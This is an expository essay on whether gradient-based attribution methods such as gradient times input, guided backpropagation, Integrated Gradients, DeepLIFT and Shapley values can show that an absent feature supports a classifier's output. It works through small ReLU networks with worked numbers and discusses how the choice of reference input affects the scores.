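# Whether gradient-based attribution can show that an absent feature supports a class

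## What an absent feature is, and how gradients pass through a ReLU network

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of dog breeds. To tell an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, it can use features the photograph contains, such as a setter's snout or feet. It can also use the absence of a feature, since a dog without a spaniel's snout is more likely to be a setter. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) use this pair of breeds in *What is Missing?* to argue that missing features are a real and neglected part of how neural networks produce their outputs.

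Feature attribution is a common way of explaining a single decision of this kind. An attribution method takes one input and one output of a model, and gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. For photographs, the features are pixels and the scores make up a heatmap. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colours as red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that suppress it. Because a heatmap scores only the pixels in the photograph, it has no place for a snout that the photograph does not contain. Researchers disagree about how serious this is and what to do about it, and the disagreement depends on small details of how networks compute.

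### Units, gates and scores

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

This sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to it, in many image classifiers the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a pre-activation of 3 unchanged and turns −3 into 0. Activity in an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Trained networks contain both kinds of weight. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced two pathways of units in the image classifier InceptionV1, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right, and found that the pathways inhibit each other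 at each step.

The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities. Attribution methods often explain the score rather than the probability, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts this convention. No ReLU follows the class score, so it can be negative.

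The gradient of a class score with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature changes and the others stay the same. By the chain rule, each path from the feature to the score contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of the nonlinear functions on it, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. At exactly zero the derivative is undefined, and software normally uses 0. For example, a path with weights 2 and −3 and one ReLU between them contributes −6 to the gradient if the ReLU's pre-activation is positive, and 0 if it is negative. Gradient methods need little compute because one backward pass through the network calculates the gradient for every input feature.

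A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Of the predicted $115,000, the first investment then accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. Those amounts come from multiplying each gradient by the value of its input, and the same recipe applied to a network is gradient times input:

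attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂(class score)/∂xᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying the gradient by the input made heatmaps much clearer than using the gradient alone. They also interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This estimate is exact for a linear model, but for a ReLU network it is exact only if no gate opens or closes as the input goes to zero.

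Results about this simple formula are also relevant to other attribution methods. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that meet three common requirements: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on a reference input; a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero; and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They prove that, for a smooth model, any such method gives scores equal to the gradient times the difference between the input and the reference input, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. They note that earlier theoretical and experimental work found that common methods behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks.

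### Three senses of "absent"

The word "absent" can describe a number in the input, a thing in the scene, or a unit inside the network, and one can be absent without the others.

In some data, a feature value of zero means absence, for instance where each feature is 1 if an item is present and 0 if it is not. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that a method that measures contributions from a reference input of zeros will always give such a feature no contribution when its value is 0. In other data, zero is a value like any other. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient's blood sugar level, where 0 would indicate a fatal condition, not missing information. A black pixel may likewise be part of the object, as in a photograph of a killer whale. Ancona and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to networks accepting only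 ordinary inputs, so any value chosen to represent "missing" is also a value that some real input could have.

Which pixels count as zero also depends on how the programmer encodes the image. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues coded the background as −1 and the pen stroke as 1, so a mid-grey pixel would have been zero, but the empty background was not. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same outputs, although one receives the images with a constant added to every pixel. The networks have the same gradients, but gradient times input produces different heatmaps because it multiplies the gradients by pixel values that include the constant in only one of the networks.

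A concept can be missing from an image without leaving a patch of zeros. In a photograph of a setter, the setter's own snout fills the place where a spaniel's snout would have been. Hesse and colleagues use "concept" to mean a family of input patterns that have the same kind of effect on a unit. A person would normally recognise the family, such as pictures of dog snouts, though the definition does not require this. In medicine, a missing concept can be the basis for a diagnosis. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) mentions two examples. A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can appear on a chest X-ray as a missing lung boundary, and a lack of normal pressure patterns in recordings from the oesophagus can indicate disease. In the oesophagus recordings, low intensities encode the missing contractions, so the absent concept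 does coincide with low input values.

Finally, a unit can be inactive, which is different from its inputs being zero. In a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew to illustrate their method, a ReLU unit has an activation of 2 when both inputs are 0, and an activation of 0 when both are −1. Units also match concepts only loosely. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so it can be active in a photograph with no cat. A detector can also be inactive when its concept is visible, because something else in the image inhibits it. The unit's output does not distinguish active suppression from a mere lack of excitation, since the ReLU maps pre-activations of −0.1 and −10 both to 0. Hesse and colleagues object for this reason to explaining a unit from its values after the ReLU.

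### Encoded absence

None of these three senses yet implies that the absence makes any difference to the output. Most photographs of setters also lack a teapot, and the setter score may be quite indifferent to teapots. Hesse and colleagues supply the missing condition with their definition of an encoded absence. Take a unit, an input x and a concept, and let C be 1 if the concept is present in the input and 0 if it is not. The unit encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if

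f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])

where f is the unit's activation. In words, adding the concept while the rest of the input stays the same lowers the activation. The unit may be a hidden one or a class score. The definition is causal, so it is not enough that a unit tends to be active in images without the concept. It also depends on the context, and a concept that lowers a unit's activation in one photograph may leave it unchanged in another.

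Nobody can carry out the comparison exactly with real photographs, because removing a snout means filling the gap with something, and the filling may introduce other concepts. Hesse and colleagues accept this and treat any practical test as an approximation of the ideal one.

Whether a feature's absence supports a class also depends on which output is being explained. Adding a spaniel's snout to an image of a setter could change the prediction to spaniel by raising the spaniel score while leaving the setter score unchanged. The setter prediction would then depend on the snout's absence, but the setter score would not encode that absence, so its attribution to the absence should be zero. If the output is instead the setter score minus the spaniel score, the absence supports the setter class, because adding the snout lowers the difference.

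A unit that encodes an absence is simple to build. Hesse and colleagues start from a unit in the previous layer that detects the concept, with activation s, and connect it to the new unit with a negative weight. With ReLU, the negative weight alone is not enough, because ReLU(−s) is 0 whether s is 0 or 1. The new unit also needs a source of positive activation to keep it above zero when the concept is missing. This source can be a bias, since ReLU(1 − s) is 1 without the concept and 0 with it. It can also be another feature. If t is the activation of that feature's detector, ReLU(t − s) is 1 when t = 1 and s = 0, and 0 for the other combinations of zeros and ones, so the unit responds to "t and not s". A third option is an average over the previous layer. The bias is the steadiest source because it does not depend on the input, but ordinary photographs contain so many other features that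 the alternatives should usually be available.

Their model for this arrangement is a circuit in the fruit fly. Rightward motion activates certain cells in the fly's visual system, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition lets the fly tell a predator from something merely moving to the right. Networks without ReLUs could represent absence in other ways. For example, a tanh unit, whose output runs from −1 to 1, could represent a concept's presence by a positive value and its absence by a negative one, with no separate source of positive activation.

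### A network with two features

Two inputs are enough to put exact numbers on the problem. Let p be the strength of a feature that supports the class, say a setter's snout, and q the strength of an inhibitory feature, say a spaniel's snout. The class score is

y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5)

Each feature has one detector. The detector for q has a bias of −0.5, so it is active only when q is above 0.5, and it connects to the score with a weight of −2. Positive activation comes from the supporting feature p.

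| Input (p, q) | ReLU(p) | ReLU(q − 0.5) | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The input to explain is (1, 0), a setter without a spaniel's snout, and its score is 1. Adding q while keeping p at 1 lowers the score to 0. The score therefore encodes the absence of q, which contributes y(1, 0) − y(1, 1) = 1 on this input. An explanation should assign this amount to q.

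The presence of p also contributes 1, since y(1, 0) − y(0, 0) = 1. The two contributions add up to more than the score of 1 because each is measured against a different altered input. Changing both features at once gives the input (0, 1) and lowers the score from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. The absence of q still contributes 1 when p is absent, since y(0, 0) − y(0, 1) = 1. Unlike a hidden ReLU unit, a class score can fall below zero, so it can register inhibition even without a positive input to offset.

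On (1, 0), q is absent in all three senses: its value is 0, the concept it stands for is missing, and its detector is inactive. But the three senses can easily differ. When q is 0.3, its value is no longer zero and the concept is faintly present, but the detector stays inactive and the score is still 1.

The question is whether a score computed by a backward pass can credit the absence of q with that 1. One view is that standard attribution cannot, because q is zero and its detector's gate is closed. Another is that comparing the input with a suitable reference input is enough, as in DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Some researchers would change the rules for propagating the signal backward through the network. Hesse and colleagues keep the rules and run attribution on inputs that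 contain the missing feature, for instance by explaining the setter score on a photograph of a spaniel. A further view is that no backward pass will find the feature, and that one has to search for a small addition to the input that would change the prediction.

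## The view that standard attribution cannot show absence

Attribution methods highlight only features present in the input, and Hesse and colleagues say they do so "by construction". On this view, a heatmap for an image of a setter would not show that the absence of a spaniel's snout supports the class "setter", even with more computation or better training. The claim is about attribution on the input being explained. Small networks are enough to test it, because one can work out by hand what an absent feature contributes and what attribution score it receives.

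### Multiplication by zero

The simplest unit that responds to "p and not q" is ReLU(p − q). When p = 1 and q = 0, its pre-activation is 1, so the gate is open and the output is 1. Changing q to 1 would lower the output to 0, so the absence of q contributes 1.

With the gate open, the gradient consists of the two weights, (1, −1). The −1 is informative, since it is the rate at which q would lower the output, and this rate holds all the way from q = 0 to q = 1. Gradient times input then multiplies each number by the value of its feature:

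p: 1 × 1 = 1

q: −1 × 0 = 0

The absent feature gets a score of zero, and would even if its weight were −100. Adding up the scores does not reveal the problem, because 1 + 0 equals the output. Shrikumar and colleagues explain in their 2017 paper that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference input of all zeros, and a feature whose value is zero does not differ from that reference. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backward in shares, has the same limitation in a ReLU network, where Ancona and colleagues prove that it gives the same scores as gradient times input.

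With DNA data, gradient times input gives most inputs a score of zero. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on sequences of 200 letters, with four inputs at each position, one each for A, C, G and T. The input for the letter that is present is 1 and the other three are 0. In every sequence, 600 of the 800 inputs are therefore zero, and only the letters that are present can get a nonzero score. If a T at some position would have ruled out the class, the scores cannot show that its absence supports the class.

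However, the zero score depends on how the programmer encodes the data. Suppose that −1 stands for the absence of q and 1 for its presence, much as Ancona and colleagues coded the background of their digits as −1. The same unit is now ReLU(p − (q + 1)/2). On the input (1, −1), its output is still 1, and its gradient for q is −0.5. Multiplying by −1 gives q a score of +0.5, so the absent feature gets credit for half of what it contributes. The "by construction" claim about gradient times input therefore holds only for features whose absence is coded as zero.

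In a photograph of a setter, few of the pixels where a spaniel's snout would go are exactly zero, so gradient times input can give them large scores. But a viewer would naturally read those scores as credit for the setter's own snout, and nothing in the heatmap would suggest a different snout.

### A detector with a closed gate

Using the gradient without the multiplication solves the problem for ReLU(p − q). It does not solve it for the two-feature network, y = ReLU(p) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5). On (1, 0), the detector for q has a pre-activation of −0.5, so its gate is closed. The only path from q to the score has a weight of 1 into the detector, a derivative of 0 at the gate and a weight of −2 out of it:

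∂y/∂q = 1 × 0 × (−2) = 0

The raw gradient is (1, 0), even though the absence of q contributes 1 to the score.

This gradient correctly measures sensitivity. The score stays at 1 while q rises from 0 to 0.5, so small changes in q have no effect. The contribution of an absence, however, depends on how the score changes between q = 0 and q = 1. The derivative at q = 0 does not capture this change if a threshold lies in between.

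One could instead calculate attributions for the detectors. The gradient of the score with respect to the output of q's detector is −2, which shows that this detector counts against the class. However, the detector's activation is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0. The gradient alone is just the detector's outgoing weight, so it is the same for a setter, a spaniel or a blank image and doesn't show how close the detector is to activating on a particular photograph. It also overstates the effect of q, because a full-strength q activates the detector only to 0.5 and so lowers the score by 1.

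In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that "a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information". They illustrated this with the small network mentioned earlier, in which a ReLU has an activation of 2 when both inputs are 0 and is inactive when both are −1. The network's output is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. At (−1, −1) both gradients are zero, so a gradient method assigns no importance to either input, although together they have lowered the output by 0.4. The inactive unit lowers the output here, whereas q's inactive detector keeps the score high in the two-feature network, but gradients miss both effects because no gradient passes through an inactive ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed comparing each unit with its activation on a reference input, which can show a difference even where the gradient is zero. They added that the sigmoid and tanh gates in recurrent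 networks have a similar problem, because their gradients are close to zero at very high and very low inputs.

### An inhibitor that switches the unit off

Gradients can also miss an inhibitor that is present. For example, on the input (p, q) = (1, 1), ReLU(p − 2q) has a pre-activation of −1, so its output and both gradients are 0. Gradient times input is therefore also 0 for both features, even though the output would be 1 if q were absent.

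A weaker inhibitor is easier to find. On the same input, ReLU(p − 0.5q) outputs 0.5 and has a gradient of (1, −0.5), so gradient times input gives q a score of −0.5. Attribution therefore detects an inhibitor that reduces the unit's activation but misses one that shuts the unit off. When the unit is off, the supporting feature p also loses its score, because no gradient passes through the unit.

The problem arises only at hidden units, because no ReLU follows the class score, but it affects any class score that depends on those units. If a network recognised setters mainly through a unit of the form ReLU(p − 2q), both snouts could receive zero attribution in a picture that contained them, and someone looking for signs of inhibition would find none.

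### When the gradient reveals an absent inhibitor

The gradient is a sum over paths, and a path with a closed gate adds nothing to it. If an absent feature inhibits the class through a single path, the raw gradient reveals the inhibition if and only if every gate on that path is open. This condition holds for ReLU(p − q) on (1, 0) but not for the two-feature network.

With several paths, an open gate somewhere is not enough. Suppose q also slightly excites the first unit of the two-feature network:

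y = ReLU(p + 0.5q) − 2 ReLU(q − 0.5)

On (1, 0), adding q lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, because the inhibiting path opens once q passes 0.5. The gradient for q at (1, 0) is +0.5. It has the wrong sign for this change because it includes only the exciting path.

How often gates are open for absent features depends on the network. A unit that reliably detects spaniel snouts should be inactive when there is no spaniel snout, so its gate should be closed in the photographs where the absence might matter. The closed gate is therefore the more serious obstacle for concepts such as snouts. An open gate is more likely where a unit combines raw input features directly, as ReLU(p − q) does.

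### Methods that discard the sign

Several widely used methods, including saliency maps, discard information that the gradient contains. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, take its absolute value, and keep the largest value across the colour channels. For ReLU(p − q) on (1, 0), the result is (1, 1). The absent q gets a score of 1, whereas gradient times input gives it 0. But ReLU(p + q) has the same saliency map on the same input, so the map cannot show whether adding q would raise or lower the class score. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides the difference between positive and negative evidence.

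The sign mattered less for Simonyan and colleagues' purposes, which were to rank pixels by their influence and to find the object in the picture. Using only class labels, not object locations, they turned the maps into bounding boxes and got a top-5 error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation competition.

Other methods drop negative signals during the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presents the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which traces one activation back to the pixels. At each layer, the deconvnet reverses the pooling, applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and then applies the layer's filters in reverse. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit's pre-activation was positive, whereas the deconvnet passes any positive backward signal, regardless of the pre-activation.

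In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through a unit only if the signal is positive and the unit was active. They did this to exclude units that lower the activation they wanted to visualise, and the resulting pictures were much sharper.

If each backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the class score, the signal reaching q's detector in the two-feature network is −2. The table gives the resulting score for q on an input without the inhibitor and on one with it.

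| Method | Score for q on (1, 0) | Score for q on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −2 |
| Saliency map | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |

All five methods miss the absent feature on (1, 0). On (1, 1), where q is present and its gate is open, the gradient and gradient times input identify q as an inhibitor. The saliency map shows that q matters but not in which direction, and the last two methods miss it. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that deconvnets and guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. A guided map can still contain negative values, because the weights of the first layer come after the last ReLU in the backward pass. These values show that a brighter pixel would weaken some detected feature that supports the class, but they do not reveal a detector whose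 activation lowers the class score.

In *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) defend leaving evidence of absence out of attribution maps. They used guided backpropagation to explain a network that decides which way up a photograph should be, and their maps highlighted outlines of light fixtures, birds and people. A pixel can raise an output by activating features that support it, or by switching off a feature that would otherwise reduce it. Joshi and Guerzhoy wanted to show only the first kind of influence. They argue that many features are absent from any image and only a few are present, so it makes less sense to include evidence of absence.

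This is a reasonable argument about clutter, and nobody would want a map that listed every missing teapot. It is weaker as an argument about what caused the output. Most absent features make no difference to the score, and a method could leave those out while keeping the ones that do. The rule can also remove credit from features that are present. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network in 2017 that is equivalent to

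y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

Here each input raises y by lowering the hidden unit's activation. When i₁ = 0.5 and i₂ = 0, the gradient for i₁ is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which correctly shows that i₁ supports the output. Guided backpropagation gives i₁ a score of 0 because it discards the negative signal, −1, that reaches the hidden unit. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit is off and the ordinary gradient is 0 too. Removing one input at a time also fails to show their support, because the other input is enough to keep the unit off.

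### Negative evidence and supporting absence

Even an attribution method that kept every sign might not show that an absence supports a class. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue that negative scores and supporting absences are different in kind. Their medical example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The first three symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, and the lack of the other two points to flu. They call sputum and chills pertinent negatives, meaning factors whose absence is necessary for the classification.

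They argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence for that class, which includes pertinent negatives. The features that attribution methods mark as negative are evidence against the class, so they are interesting but secondary. In one of their pictures of a handwritten 4, a small curve at the upper left makes the digit less like a 4 and received negative relevance. The horizontal line that would turn the 4 into a 9 is missing from the picture, and its absence is a reason to classify the digit as a 4.

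"Explanations Based on the Missing" (Dhurandhar et al., 2018) compares its method, which searches for a small addition that changes the prediction, with layer-wise relevance propagation and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For a handwritten 3, the search found a short line at the top that would make the digit a 5. Neither relevance propagation nor LIME highlighted that line. The black background was neutral in the relevance maps, as expected from multiplication by pixel values of zero.

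The distinction is sound for a single input. On (1, 1), q is present and counts against the setter class, while on (1, 0) its absence counts in favour of that class. A feature can't be both present and absent on one input, so the negative scores in a picture of a setter are never a list of the absences that support "setter".

The distinction mostly disappears when two inputs are compared. The definition of an encoded absence compares the output with and without the concept, and the comparison can be read in either direction. In the two-feature network, adding q to (1, 0) changes the score by −1, and removing it from (1, 1) changes the score by +1. Similarly, a doctor who knows that chills count against flu in one patient has a reason to take their absence as support for flu in another. A negative score on an input that contains the feature can therefore be evidence that the feature's absence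 supports the class on another input. Gradient times input gives q a score of −2 on (1, 1), which has the right sign but is twice the right size. This is because the method extends the slope of −2 to values of q below 0.5, where the score is flat.

The sign of an attribution is only useful if the attribution explains the right output. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature which weakly raises a class score can get a negative attribution when the method explains the softmax probability. For example, suppose a model has only two classes, setter and spaniel, with equal scores, and a feature adds 1 to the setter score and 3 to the spaniel score. The probability of "setter" falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, although the setter score has gone up. The negative sign would then reflect competition from the spaniel class, and the setter score would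 not encode the feature's absence. Signs can also be unreliable. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods predicted the sign of contributions poorly on Inception V3, a large image classifier.

The other input must also resemble the first in the ways that matter. A photograph of a spaniel, (0, 1), contains q but lacks p. For ReLU(p − q), the pre-activation on this input is −1 and the gradient is zero, so the photograph gives no sign that q inhibits the unit, even though the absence of q is worth 1 on the setter photograph. The opposite error is possible too. Let r be a third feature, such as a spaniel's long ears, and let the score be

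y = p − ReLU(q + r − 1)

The gradient for q is −1 on a spaniel with both features. On a setter with neither feature, adding q alone leaves the score at 1, because the inhibiting unit activates only when q and r sum to more than 1. The negative gradient is correct for the spaniel, even though the absence of q contributes nothing to the setter's score.

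## The view that comparison with a reference input is enough

To say that something is missing from a photograph is to compare the photograph with one that contains it. Gradient times input implicitly compares the photograph with an input of zeros, which has no spaniel's snout either. On this view, the problem is the reference input, not the backward pass. If the user compares the setter with an input that has a spaniel's snout, the attribution will credit the snout's absence.

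Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, base the need for a reference input on how people assign blame. People blame a cause by imagining what would have happened without it, and the reference input represents that alternative. When the cause is a missing feature, imagining the outcome without that cause means putting the feature back. Sarpong and Commey add that every method whose scores sum to a difference in output has a reference, even if the user never chose one.

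### Three ways to divide a difference

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, follows a straight line from the reference input x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For ReLU networks, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

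The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows what the path adds. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the reference x′ = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives x a score of 1. The ReLU is active on the reference and inactive on the input, just as q's detector would be if the reference contained a spaniel's snout.

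DeepLIFT gets past a closed gate without following a path, by comparing each unit's values on the reference and on the input. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences:

m = (change in activation) / (change in pre-activation)

Shrikumar and colleagues call m a multiplier. A linear layer uses its weights as multipliers, and the backward pass combines multipliers in the same way as the chain rule combines derivatives. A feature's score is its combined multiplier times its difference from the reference. In the example, the pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and the activation from 1 to 0, so m = (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, and x again gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. DeepLIFT scores are complete as well. (A further DeepLIFT rule deals with units whose inputs conflict.)

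Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is its average effect over all the possible orders. The references can come from a whole background distribution. For a set S of features that have their actual values, let v(S) be the average output when the other features take their values from a random reference. With d features, the score of feature i is

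φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the background distribution as what gives feature absence its meaning. "Absent" here has a technical sense, namely that a reference value has replaced the actual one. If the reference contains a spaniel's snout, the snout is present in the image whenever the feature q is "absent" in this sense.

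Shapley values require a lot of computation for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one ordering of the features requires one run of the network per feature, or 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Integrated Gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

### The setter against three references

The two-feature network gives the setter, (1, 0), a score of 1. The table shows how Integrated Gradients explains this score with three reference inputs.

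| Reference (p, q) | Output at reference | Score for p | Score for q | Sum of scores | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

With the reference (0, 1), the path consists of the points (α, 1 − α). The gradient for p is 1 along the whole path, and p changes by 1, so p gets an attribution of 1. The gradient for q is −2 in the first half of the path, where q is above 0.5, and 0 after that. Its average is −1, and q changes by −1, so q gets an attribution of (−1) × (−1) = 1.

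DeepLIFT gives the same result. Between this reference and the input, the pre-activation of q's detector falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and its activation falls from 0.5 to 0. The multiplier at the gate is therefore 0.5, where the gradient was 0. The weights into and out of the detector are 1 and −2, so the combined multiplier is −1. Since q changes by −1, its attribution is 1. For p, the multiplier and the difference are both 1, so its attribution is also 1.

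Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. With 20 equal steps ending at the input, only nine points have q above 0.5, so q gets a score of 0.9 and the scores add up to 1.9 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sum and using more steps if the error is too large.

The absence of q contributes 1 to the setter's score, and two of the three references give it that value. The zero in the top row is also correct. Neither the setter nor the empty input has a spaniel's snout, so the snout cannot explain how they differ. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says explicit references have the advantage of making clear what the scores explain, but warns that choosing a reference can be difficult. To explain a weather forecast, one could compare it with the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another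 forecast from the same ensemble.

In the two-feature network, each feature has its own detector, and Shapley values with any of these references match the scores in the table. The methods can disagree when both features feed the same unit. For example, ReLU(p − 2q) outputs 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on the reference (0, 1). Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give p a third of the difference and q two thirds, while Shapley values give them half each. Adding q to the setter would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so all three methods understate how much q's absence contributes when p is present. With the reference (1, 1), q gets the full 1 because it is the only feature that differs from the input.

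DeepLIFT scores can also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). On the input (3, 1), with a reference of zeros, the Rescale rule gives the inhibitory feature x₂ a score of −0.5 in the first network and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives it −0.5 in both, because it uses only the gradients of the overall function.

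A positive score for q is ambiguous, because a feature that supports the class and is present only in the input would also score 1. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) separate an Integrated Gradients score into the product of two factors, the input's difference from the reference and the average gradient. With the reference (0, 1), both factors are 1 for p and −1 for q. The negative factors mean that q counts against the class and that the input has less of it than the reference does. A heatmap that shows only the product omits the signs of the factors.

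### Choosing a reference without knowing what is missing

In practice, the reference is often all zeros, so absent features encoded as zero still get a score of zero, which the choice of reference was supposed to avoid. Hesse and colleagues used this reference when they tested Integrated Gradients on a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. For the output "no green pixel", Integrated Gradients gave credit only to pixels of other colours. The experiment shows that the method misses the absence with a zero reference, but not whether it would do so with a reference that contains a green pixel.

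The original advice on choosing a reference also works against crediting absent features. Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the scores reflect properties of the input and not of the reference. For images, they suggest a black image. The credit for q in the table comes from a feature that only the reference has, so a reference that followed this advice would remove that credit.

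A more basic difficulty is that someone who constructs the reference (0, 1) by hand must already suspect that spaniel snouts matter. Attribution can then confirm the suspicion and measure the effect, but it hasn't discovered the missing feature. The formal requirements on attribution don't help the user choose a reference, because they apply after the user has fixed one. Completeness, for example, holds in every row of the table. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction.

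Morasso and colleagues propose a criterion for references that does not depend on the missing feature. They argue that a neutral reference must lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours no class. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input, and they demonstrate it on synthetic data. But neutrality alone does not determine how much credit an absent feature gets, which also depends on how the algorithm selects among neutral points. Suppose the two-feature network predicts "setter" when y is positive. Then (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.75) all lie on the boundary, since y is 0 at each of them, but they give q scores of 0, 1 and 0.5.

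Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify the reference as a prediction instead of an input. Their method changes the input in small steps until the model considers all classes about equally likely, then integrates gradients along this route. But the steps follow gradients, so a closed gate can still hide a missing feature. Suppose the two-feature network has a second class whose score is always 0, and the method is used without the smoothing it applies to images. At (1, 0) the gradient for q is zero, so the route reduces p until the classes tie. It never adds q, so q gets no credit. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that the target could instead favour a chosen alternative class. This would bring in q if that class's score rose with q from the start.

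A simpler option is to use real inputs from another class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that detects tumours in microscope slides. The model represents each small patch of a slide as a vector of learned features. Vu and colleagues found that a zero vector could have an unintended meaning, that the dataset average was skewed towards the most common class, and that random patches sometimes came from the same class as the slide. They therefore explain a tumour slide using reference patches from slides without tumours. They report clearer maps, and say that such references also improve ordinary Integrated Gradients.

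The user then needs to know which class to compare with, but not which feature is missing. For the setter, a photograph of a spaniel would serve as the reference (0, 1). But the contrastive method is less suitable for absences than ordinary Integrated Gradients. It explains the squared distance between the model's outputs on the input and on the reference, and squaring removes the direction of the change. In the two-feature network, it gives q a score of +1 for the input (1, 0) with the reference (1, 1), and also +1 when the input and reference are swapped. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it distinguishes an inhibitor's absence from its presence.

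### Averaging over a background distribution

A user who does not want to choose a reference class can average attributions over references from the whole dataset. Shapley values allow this directly, and Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients. Suppose half the references are setters, (1, 0), and half are spaniels, (0, 1). When the input is a setter, p and q each get 0 credit against a setter reference and 1 against a spaniel reference, so each averages 0.5. These averages add up to 1, which is the setter's score minus the average reference score of 0.

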